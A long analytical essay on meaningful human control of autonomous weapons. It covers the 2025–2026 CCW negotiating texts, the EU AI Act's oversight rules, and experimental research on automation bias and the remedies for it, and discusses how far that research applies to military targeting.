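The dispute over word order was really about whether people must be able to act on their judgement after they have activated a weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the United States objected to joining judgement and control "in a single package". The United States thought a single standard would leave more room for conflicting interpretations, and wanted the group to spell out existing law instead.

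In den Bosch then proposed "control and human judgement". People would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that using the weapon would be lawful. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the delegates' responses.

Israel supported the new order because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Israel objected even to the chair's condition that people determine whether an attack will be lawful, because that condition might require a decision for each use.

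The United Kingdom supported the change for a different reason. It argued that armed forces may need other controls besides human mechanisms to comply with IHL, and that the essential thing is to keep human judgement about the law. An automatic lock that prevents a weapon from firing into a protected area would be one of these other controls, and it may work better than an operator who has to notice a boundary on a screen.

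Pakistan answered that people set those limits too. It warned that using "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine controls itself. Finland gave this worry some support by saying that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after direct human control had ended. Such a function might well save lives, but it gives the operator no control.

Singapore's main concern was an Irish proposal to require that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Bainbridge's work supports Singapore's premise about human speed, but that limit could justify either an exception for missile defences or a ban on weapons that act too quickly for anyone to supervise.

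Norway was willing to accept the new word order if the rest of the text preserved the substance of human control. It objected that a decision before activation is not always enough, because IHL requires constant care and circumstances can change. Its own wording would have required people to remain able to act when they needed to reassess an attack, but not to control the weapon at every moment. Pakistan likewise distinguished between acting carefully and being able to act. A commander might check an area thoroughly at dawn before sending a munition to search it. If refugees arrive at noon, the earlier check will not protect them unless someone can still restrict or stop the munition.

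This distinction matters more than word order. In Sheridan's terms, the looser reading would count planning and instructing as control, while the stricter one would also preserve some ability to intervene. At the end, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgement" neither created a new legal standard nor required constant direct control.

### Control over effects

The ICRC did not ask for constant direct control either. It told delegates that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. An artillery crew cannot steer an ordinary shell after firing it, but can control its effects by choosing the shell, the aim point and when to fire, for example by waiting until a road is empty. The ICRC wants similar limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration, so that users can anticipate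 what the weapon will do.

This view makes the limits indispensable, so the ICRC insisted that states had to apply all the measures listed in the draft, although the details could vary. Israel and Canada saw the measures as possible tools, not obligations. China wanted to delete the references to duration and area and keep only the types of target. If states may choose freely from the list, they can say they control a weapon's effects without accepting any particular limit on it.

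ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships. Unlike a tank, a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The December draft had included a limit to military objects, but the July draft did not. Such a limit would spare operators some of their hardest judgements, including whether a person is a fighter or is trying to surrender.

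### The November mandate

In November 2026, the Review Conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The word "instrument" leaves the legal form open, and because the mandate requires consensus, a single state can still block the result.

Austria had wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide which forms of human control to use. On 6 November, two weeks before the conference began its final decisions, the German parliament's research service considered a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. Its paper, Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), discusses criteria for effective human control, including understanding the system, monitoring it and being able to intervene effectively.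 Negotiators could include such criteria and the provisions deleted in September in an instrument, but the mandate does not require this.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Civilian law in the European Union goes further on automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

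The Act describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This is more specific than the GGE's December clause because it defines the bias and connects it to systems that give recommendations. But the Act requires only awareness, which may or may not reduce the bias.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. However, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require anyone to confirm a match when an army uses such a system to choose a target. IHL still requires the army to do everything feasible to verify the target, but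 it does not specify how many people must check.

The AI Act could still serve as a model for weapons rules. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session that compared the Act with South Korea's AI law to see how states could put human judgement and control into practice.

### Sharkey's conditions against the texts

Comparison with Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful human control shows where the texts are least detailed. For the GGE, the table uses the December draft because that draft has the most explicit wording on operators.

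| Sharkey's condition | US directive | GGE draft, December 2025 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area | No | No | No; overseers must understand the system |
| Noticing and reacting to changes | The weapon must stop or ask if it cannot stay within set limits | Only through the general duty to take precautions | Monitoring for anomalies in the system |
| Active thought about the attack | Judgement, at an "appropriate" level | A person should assess the legal obligations | Ability to interpret and reject the output |
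| Enough time to deliberate | No | No | No |
| A quick way to suspend or abort | Procedures for deactivation | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | A safe way to stop |

None of the texts adopts the first or fourth condition. They come closer to the third, but a lawyer or commander could assess the legal obligations before an operation without the operator thinking about a particular target. The texts also permit approval control and veto control, both of which Sharkey rejects.

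States have practical reasons not to set a single minimum time for reviewing a target, because five minutes would be far too long for missile defence and might be too short for an attack on an apartment building. They could still require commanders to set a minimum for each type of operation and explain it in a legal review. Without such a rule, an army could follow every clause on interfaces and training and still give an officer only 20 seconds to review each target.

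The texts also use only part of the research. Automation bias appears by name in the AI Act and the December draft, and all three texts reflect the finding that people need to understand a machine's limits. None of them restricts how long an operator may watch a screen or how many weapons one person may supervise. The GGE's deleted limit on engagements would have restricted the weapon, but a commander could still have given one operator 20 weapons to watch.

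## Can design, training or a second person correct the errors?

Rules that call for training, clear interfaces and measures against automation bias protect people only if those remedies work. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly on students and online volunteers. Letting trainees experience a machine's failures reduces later errors, though mainly the kinds they practised on. Making people think before they take a machine's advice helps in some tasks. There is weaker evidence for showing explanations or confidence figures, or for adding a second crew member.

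### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students learned to find faults by hand, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two faults out of ten.

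The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of those who had only been warned also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second missed fault the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had by then experienced a miss themselves. At the end the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Experiencing misses in training made students check the system about a third more often while the aid was silent, but did not make them more likely to question its diagnoses.

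An earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Drills with false alarms might therefore teach an air-defence crew to question the label "hostile missile" without teaching it to look for a real missile that the software has discarded as rain. Puscas adds that operators need further training if a system continues to learn. An update could replace the failures a crew has practised on with new ones.

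Seeing an aid fail early can make people much less likely to follow its wrong advice later. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 students did a similar task, and half of them saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The students who had seen the early error didn't take significantly longer to check the aid's advice. The longest sessions lasted two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of correct advice.

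Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence they needed to reject it, though four of the five seemed not to have properly taken it in. The numbers are small, but they qualify Skitka's conclusion that people who follow wrong advice have mostly failed to check. Putting the contrary evidence on an officer's screen, and even making her open it, may not stop her from following wrong advice.

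### Lectures, prompts and a second person

Skitka also tested simpler remedies in the flight simulator she had used to compare students with and without an aid. 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Some students learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

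The prompt had no significant effect. Of the six wrong directives, crews who had learned that they could check followed an average of 3.84, those who had learned that they must check followed 3.31, and those who had heard about the errors followed 2.59. The last group followed significantly fewer than either of the others but missed just as many unannounced events. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, since a short explanation reduced one of its two errors by about a third, though it left most of that error and did not reduce the other. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is compatible with training making it less common.

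The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although two people who each independently overlooked 40% of wrong directives would together miss only 16%. But the co-pilots in the experiment had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilots could press the buttons. The result therefore applies more to a busy assistant than to two people who each examine the evidence and must both agree, as the AI Act requires for some biometric systems. A second officer who can see that a colleague has already approved a target isn't an independent check either. Aboard the USS Vincennes, several people repeated one another's mistakes.

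### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a related result from a simulated combat identification task, in which 52 students had an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

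Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel responsible already, so an experimenter's demand adds little. The effect of accountability probably also depends on what people have to answer for. If a commander only asks why an attack took so long, accountability will encourage officers to approve targets faster.

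### Confidence figures, explanations and forced deliberation

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. In an online experiment, 199 American adults looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation estimating the carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour. Others also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain.

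Three more designs used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance and is meant to make people reason for themselves. Depending on the design, participants had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

| Questions | No AI | Explanation, with or without confidence figure | Cognitive forcing |
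|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple explanations and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but it did not improve accuracy across all the questions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people still did far better without it.

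Neither the confidence figure nor the choice among the three forcing designs made a significant difference. This experiment therefore doesn't favor a rule that officers must decide before they see the software's answer over one that makes them wait. Both rules would take time. At 60 targets an hour, a 30-second wait for each one would use up half of an officer's working time. To decide first, an officer also needs evidence she can judge for herself, which she wouldn't have if the software gave her only a name and a score.

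*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that the most effective interventions tend to frustrate people and that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. The evidence in *To Trust or to Think* is milder, since people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations, but not as significantly harder to use, less trustworthy or less appealing. The 2026 study also says the earlier experiment made people consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of that experiment's three designs did this, so that remedy would need a separate test.

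More recent evidence suggests that whether explanations help depends heavily on the task. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation that outlines a supposed rocket launcher on the video might therefore reduce overreliance, because an officer can check it by looking. One that cites a man's pattern of phone calls probably would not. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice, which is useful only when the advice is right. They had this effect on the sceptical Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments.

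The same review reports that three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in a study with 373 participants. They were least effective with people who don't enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference on their hardest measure, which required participants to identify both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The failure in the psychiatric study is discouraging for weapons, because judging whether a person is dangerous is much closer to an officer's task than finding the starchiest food on a plate. *AI Watchdog* also notes that most of the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from studies of single decisions. As of August 2026, it had not been tested against manipulation in a long exchange with a chatbot.

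Few of these remedies have faced a test with trained operators, and none of the experiments reproduced the pressure of a real attack.

| Remedy | Cost in time and workload | Trained operators tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures in training | Simulator time, and sometimes more checking on the job | No, only students |
| Training that names the errors | A short addition to existing training | No, only students |
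| Accountability | Time to review decisions afterwards | Airline pilots, with no significant effect |
| A second crew member | Up to twice the staff | Airline pilots, but with no one-person crews for comparison |
| Confidence figures | A little reading with each decision | No, only online volunteers |
| Explanations | Reading and checking with each decision | Israeli military personnel, whose distrust they reduced |
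| Deciding first or waiting | An unaided judgement or a delay for every target | No, mainly online volunteers |

### Can oversight make a faulty system acceptable?

If human oversight often fails, a rule that requires it may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green (2021) makes this argument about courts, police forces and welfare agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule it, and the strictest called for "meaningful" human involvement.

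Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overruled risk assessment software, but often to detain defendants it had recommended for release. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

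Green then argues that human oversight makes faulty software seem legitimate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court had serious doubts about the risk assessment tool COMPAS, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. Green objects that the tool is pointless if judges would have given the same sentences without it, and that if it does change their sentences, their discretion doesn't remove its errors. A treaty that requires human oversight could have the same effect on how weapons are judged. A government that would never let a targeting program attack by itself might accept the program if an officer has to press a button.

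Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence on judges is also hard to interpret, because they have to weigh considerations that the software leaves out, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake. His point about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because reviewers who catch some errors may still catch too few to justify using a system that nobody would have accepted without human review.

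Oversight can also determine who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who is held responsible when a system she had little control over fails. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director over the lost F/A-18 arguably put him in this position, since others had designed the automatic mode and decided how to train him.

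This makes accountability harder to use as a remedy. It is reasonable to hold an officer accountable for not opening the video if she had time to open it. Blaming her for a false label she could not check does nothing to prevent the next false label. People also don't always blame the operator. In some experiments, participants held a person less responsible for a biased decision when an AI system had contributed to it.

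One reply to Green is that weak oversight is a reason to improve and test it. The training experiments support this, because a single early failure greatly reduced the number of students who followed wrong advice. CSET likewise treats automation bias as a problem that users, designers and organisations can each help reduce. Green does not want to abandon oversight either. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Armed forces would resist seeking public approval, but they could submit the evidence to the lawyers and officials who review new weapons. The reply to Green is convincing only if somebody has to produce that evidence and a bad result can stop the system from being used.

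### Testing how many errors people catch

A rule could require a measured result instead of an interface feature. Before an armed force used a targeting system, evaluators would plant errors in a realistic exercise and count how many the operators caught. Skitka in effect ran such a test when she hid 12 errors among 100 events. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine.

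Evaluators would also have to count the correct recommendations that operators rejected, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. The exercise would need the same time limits, shift lengths and number of targets as real operations. Otherwise an army could pass with rested officers who take ten minutes over each target, then give them only 20 seconds per target in a war.

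Six planted errors would be too few. If an operator catches all six, evaluators can be 95% confident only that she catches more than about 61% of such errors, since someone with a 61% chance of catching each one would catch all six about one time in 20. She would have to catch 29 out of 29 for evaluators to be equally confident that she catches more than 90%.

The errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people check more carefully when they expect mistakes. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 2,900 to encounter 29 errors, which would take 483 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers could split the work, at about 24 hours each, but the result would then describe the group and could hide one careless reviewer.

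An average across all planted errors could also hide poor performance on the first one. In the spacecraft experiment, the students who had only been warned became much better at noticing silent faults after a single failure. Evaluators should therefore report the first planted error separately, since it best represents an officer who has come to trust the system. The same improvement suggests that planting errors regularly would help keep officers alert, so the test could also serve as training.

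This method works only when the correct answer is known. For example, evaluators could deliberately mislabel a clinic as an arms depot or attach an old photograph to a new target. They could not score judgements of proportionality this way, but they could check whether an officer had noticed the facts her judgement depends on, such as children in a courtyard.

A failed test should have consequences for more people than the operator. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on how the organisations using the systems arrange the work. A test of the whole arrangement would cover both design and working conditions, because a confusing display or an overloaded shift would lower the score. If the only response to a low score were to replace the officer, the test would create another moral crumple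 zone. The rule could instead require the army to assign each officer fewer targets or withdraw the software until its crews pass.

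## Does the research apply to military targeting?

The research is a good guide to whether people notice a machine's factual mistakes, such as a clinic labelled as an arms depot, but a poor guide to whether they weigh civilian deaths correctly against military advantage. The experiments seem to underestimate the danger, because officers in real attacks rarely learn of their mistakes and have enemies who try to deceive them. The experiments could also overestimate it because of the number of people who plan a real attack.

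### The case for applying it

Much of the research began with military work. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, and Fitts's group advised on air traffic control while the United States was planning automated air defences. The American defence think tank CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, a late-1950s network that combined radar reports to track aircraft and showed its operators which defences could intercept them. The operators then ordered the attack. Many air-defence crews still divide the work with their computers in roughly this way.

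Similar errors also occur in very different jobs. Airline pilots, students supervising a simulated spacecraft and radiologists reading scans have all missed problems that an automated aid did not report, or accepted its wrong advice. Because their equipment and training differ, the most likely explanation is that they all have limited attention and expect the aid to be right, which is also true of military officers.

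Medical researchers are nevertheless cautious about extrapolating even within medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for people who perform ultrasound scans, draws on experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology. It calls applying them to ultrasound an extrapolation, because nobody has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong advice during a scan. Applying them to air strikes is a much larger extrapolation. A laboratory pattern also may not appear in a realistic workplace. In Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator, the nuclear crews' awareness rose with automation, although theory predicted it would fall.

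### Judgements without a right answer

The gauges in Skitka's flight simulator were always correct, so she could count the students' errors. Some questions about targets also have a correct answer, such as whether a building is the one in a photograph or whether a truck is carrying hay or rockets. Errors in judging proportionality are harder to count, because lawyers and officers who accept the same rule disagree about what it permits.

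Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, measured that disagreement. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics in law and ethics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The academics and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but members of each group did not come reasonably close to agreeing with one another. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

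Error rates from simulators are therefore irrelevant to how often officers would approve disproportionate attacks, since nobody can say which officers were wrong. But an experimenter can find out whether software changes their judgement. If 30 of 100 officers approve a strike without advice, and 60 of another 100 approve the same strike when software recommends it, the recommendation has apparently doubled the approvals, whether or not the strike was proportionate.

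Legal training might limit that influence. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken found that the wording of a case had very little effect on judges assessing proportionality, although they remained open to other biases in unrelated decisions. This is mildly encouraging about the lawyers who advise commanders. But the judges were applying a test from constitutional law, and a change of wording is a weaker influence than a computer's recommendation.

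The legal scholar Amichai Cohen concluded from the disagreement among experts that proportionality should depend more on how a force reaches its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Research on supervisors is useful for the first of these because it can help predict whether an officer will notice children in a courtyard before she decides, although it can't be used to determine how many deaths are too many.

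### Targeting by committee

Most experiments put one person in front of a screen. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, shows how little this resembles a planned NATO attack. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than 50 practitioners. She describes a cycle of six phases, which often overlap:

1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives.
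2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and draw up a list in order of priority.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the results, which may change the objectives.

Analysts can spend months on the second phase. They study how an enemy's air defences or fuel supplies work as a whole, then propose targets that working groups review several times. A board that can include legal and political advisers presents the results to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target. The important decisions may be made weeks before a pilot releases a bomb.

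When several people review a planned attack, experiments on one person probably overstate how easily a machine's mistake leads to a strike, because a lawyer or a second analyst may catch it. How much these reviewers help depends on whether they have separate evidence. If software wrongly labels a school as a barracks and every reviewer relies on that label, each approves the strike without checking anything new. Ekelhof similarly describes targeting as a chain of steps, in which decisions at one step limit the control people have at the others.

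She also thinks the debate about autonomous weapons has neglected the software that intelligence analysts use. At the time, analysts could process only 10–15% of the video from American drones. If software selects what they watch, nobody later in the chain can notice what it left out. The findings on omission errors would then apply to analysts' work, long before anyone fires a weapon. Her view is compatible with that of CNA (2018), an American research organisation, which concluded from battlefield data that human control of the trigger alone would not adequately protect civilians.

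Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, is more optimistic about the process. He concluded that weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, as long as states followed similar steps and people decided when and how to use the weapons. His argument is plausible for a slow campaign with a large staff, but less so if the software that speeds up targeting also reduces the staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell had relied on more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 could have noticed a mistake, so the experiments on lone supervisors become more relevant as staffs shrink.

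Ekelhof left self-defence out of her analysis because crews under attack have no time for an elaborate process. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in that position, and a person at a screen is a fair model of their work.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes trust in a machine as adjusting over time to its performance. That adjustment requires the operator to see how the machine performed. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had only been warned about failures did much better after a silent fault had caught them out. An officer who never discovers her first mistake has no such reason to check more carefully.

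The last phase of Ekelhof's cycle is supposed to provide feedback, but the feedback is uneven. Staff can usually see whether a bomb hit the right coordinates, but harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, and finding it can require investigators on the ground. Suppose an officer approves strikes on 50 buildings and sees every bomb hit its target. She has good reason to think the system works well, even if there were families in five of the buildings.

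Experiments in which people discover failures therefore probably underestimate how long misplaced trust can last in war. Misplaced distrust could last just as long, because an officer who rejects a correct recommendation may never learn that it was correct. The distrust Israeli personnel showed in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments might not fade with use.

Even a complete count of the dead would be imperfect feedback, because a careful attack can kill civilians whom nobody could have expected to be there, and a reckless one can, by luck, kill none. JINSA's *Disproportionate confusion about proportionality* argues for this reason that critics must judge the decision to attack, not its outcome. To learn from a strike, an officer would need to know who died and what she could have found out beforehand.

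*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. It simulates an operator and an AI system assessing proportionality together, with starting scores of 0.50 for the operator's expertise and 0.40 for the AI's competence. Feedback between them raises both scores and adjusts trust within the first 30 minutes. But this is a mathematical model with no human participants, and the improvement depends on useful feedback, which a real planning cell may not get.

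### An enemy who looks for failures

Experimenters usually scatter an aid's failures through a session so that participants can't predict them. In war, an enemy tries to find out what makes the software fail so that it can cause the same failure again. The ICRC has warned that people can trick machine-learning systems with deceptive inputs. Suppose software misses one missile launcher in 100 during testing, but the enemy finds a tarpaulin pattern that hides a launcher every time. Users who rely on the test figure will then trust the software too much.

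Error rates would therefore probably be higher in a war against a capable enemy than in the laboratory. Officers would not necessarily be more biased towards the machine. In the complacency experiments, people monitored an aid more closely when its reliability kept changing, and a crew that expects deception may also check more. The crew may also become too suspicious. For example, if fighters disguise a command post as a clinic, officers have a reason to doubt the next real clinic.

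An enemy can also force operators to decide quickly. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings calls time pressure one of the biggest problems when a target's identity is uncertain. Experiments that allow ten seconds for a decision are realistic for missile defence. They are much less relevant to an attack on a building that analysts have studied for a month, where any hurry would be the army's own choice. But planned attacks can give way to hurried ones during a war. Ekelhof reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans and in Libya. After that, forces may have to react to whatever targets appear.

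### Software that learns

The automation in the older experiments mostly followed fixed rules, and engineers could usually work out afterwards why it had failed. Software that learns from examples is harder to anticipate. The ICRC distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). An image-recognition program could be right 99 times in 100 without its user knowing which image it will get wrong. It can also make mistakes that no person would make.

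This weakens the case for training more than it weakens the findings about bias. Practising with failures protected students mainly against the kinds they had practised on, which is less helpful if nobody can list the kinds in advance. An officer who sees the picture might easily catch a school bus labelled as a tank, but if she sees only the word "tank" and a score, the mistake looks the same as a correct label. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its answers become harder to check.

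Radiologists already use machine-learning software, and in experiments with commercial products they made the same two kinds of error that Mosier and Skitka described in the 1990s. The tendency is evidently not limited to software that follows fixed rules.

### Does experience protect people?

Students made up a large share of the participants in supervisory control experiments, and sessions usually lasted an hour or two. The results could overstate the effects on trained officers because students lack experience, or understate them because participants had little time to get used to the aid. The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from radiology, where researchers have tested beginners and specialists on the same images.

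In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. In half of the scans, the product had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

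| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Harmless findings rated certainly normal, no AI | Same findings, falsely marked by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the specialists reading mammograms still did much worse when the advice was wrong, while those looking for aneurysms were unaffected. The aneurysm result is easy to overvalue because it comes from only three specialists. The mammogram experiment has the same weakness as the Tomahawk experiment, because it compares wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.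 Still, an aid that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases ought to make people suspicious, and many of the radiologists reading mammograms followed it anyway.

Wrong AI advice seems to affect students most. In an X-ray experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants. Results from students therefore probably overstate how often trained people follow wrong advice, though trained people probably do follow it sometimes.

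People may be more easily misled when software misses something than when it raises a false alarm. In July 2026 researchers at the University of Nottingham published an experiment in which ten mammography readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the tool missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. When the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, compared with 21% without the tool. If officers behave similarly, software that fails to mark civilians would be more dangerous than software that marks too many.

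The Nottingham team also tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' gaze settled 6% less often than without AI, and each pause was 4% shorter. These changes are small compared with the drop in cancers found. The readers kept looking at the images, although these averages could hide a shift of attention away from the tumour itself.

The closest evidence on military personnel comes from Kahn and colleagues' test of West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as young members of the public. But the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the experiment didn't measure omission errors. Officers with 20 years' service might do better still. They might also do worse, because an officer can review targets for years without finding out whether those judgments were right, while radiologists can often find out from a later biopsy.

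### Who pays for a mistake?

The pilots in these experiments sat in simulators and risked nothing except embarrassment. The experiments therefore measured professional habit, which officers also have. In real operations, a pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot may die with the passengers, while an officer who approves a wrong target usually endangers strangers far away. This difference in personal risk doesn't show that officers would check less carefully than the pilots in the experiments did, or that the experiments understate the problem.

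Radiologists are a closer comparison because their mistakes also harm someone else. Two of the radiologists tested by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to order further examinations of anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. An officer could feel similar pressure to approve a target the software has named. If she rejects a man who later kills soldiers from her own side, somebody will ask why she overruled the software, but perhaps nobody will question her if she approves a man who was a civilian.

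Air-defence crews face the opposite risk from pilots, because they may be killed if they hold fire. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming straight at them. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were in no danger themselves, but they distrusted recommendations most when many civilians would be harmed. Because of this difference in risk, the laboratory findings could understate or overstate the effects in military targeting, depending largely on which mistakes a commander punishes.

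### What secrecy hides

Researchers can sometimes use the records that airlines and hospitals keep, but armed forces keep theirs secret, often for good reasons. Ekelhof had unusual access, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence cleared her article before publication and her interviewees remain anonymous. She could describe how targeting is meant to work and what practitioners find difficult, but not how often it goes wrong.

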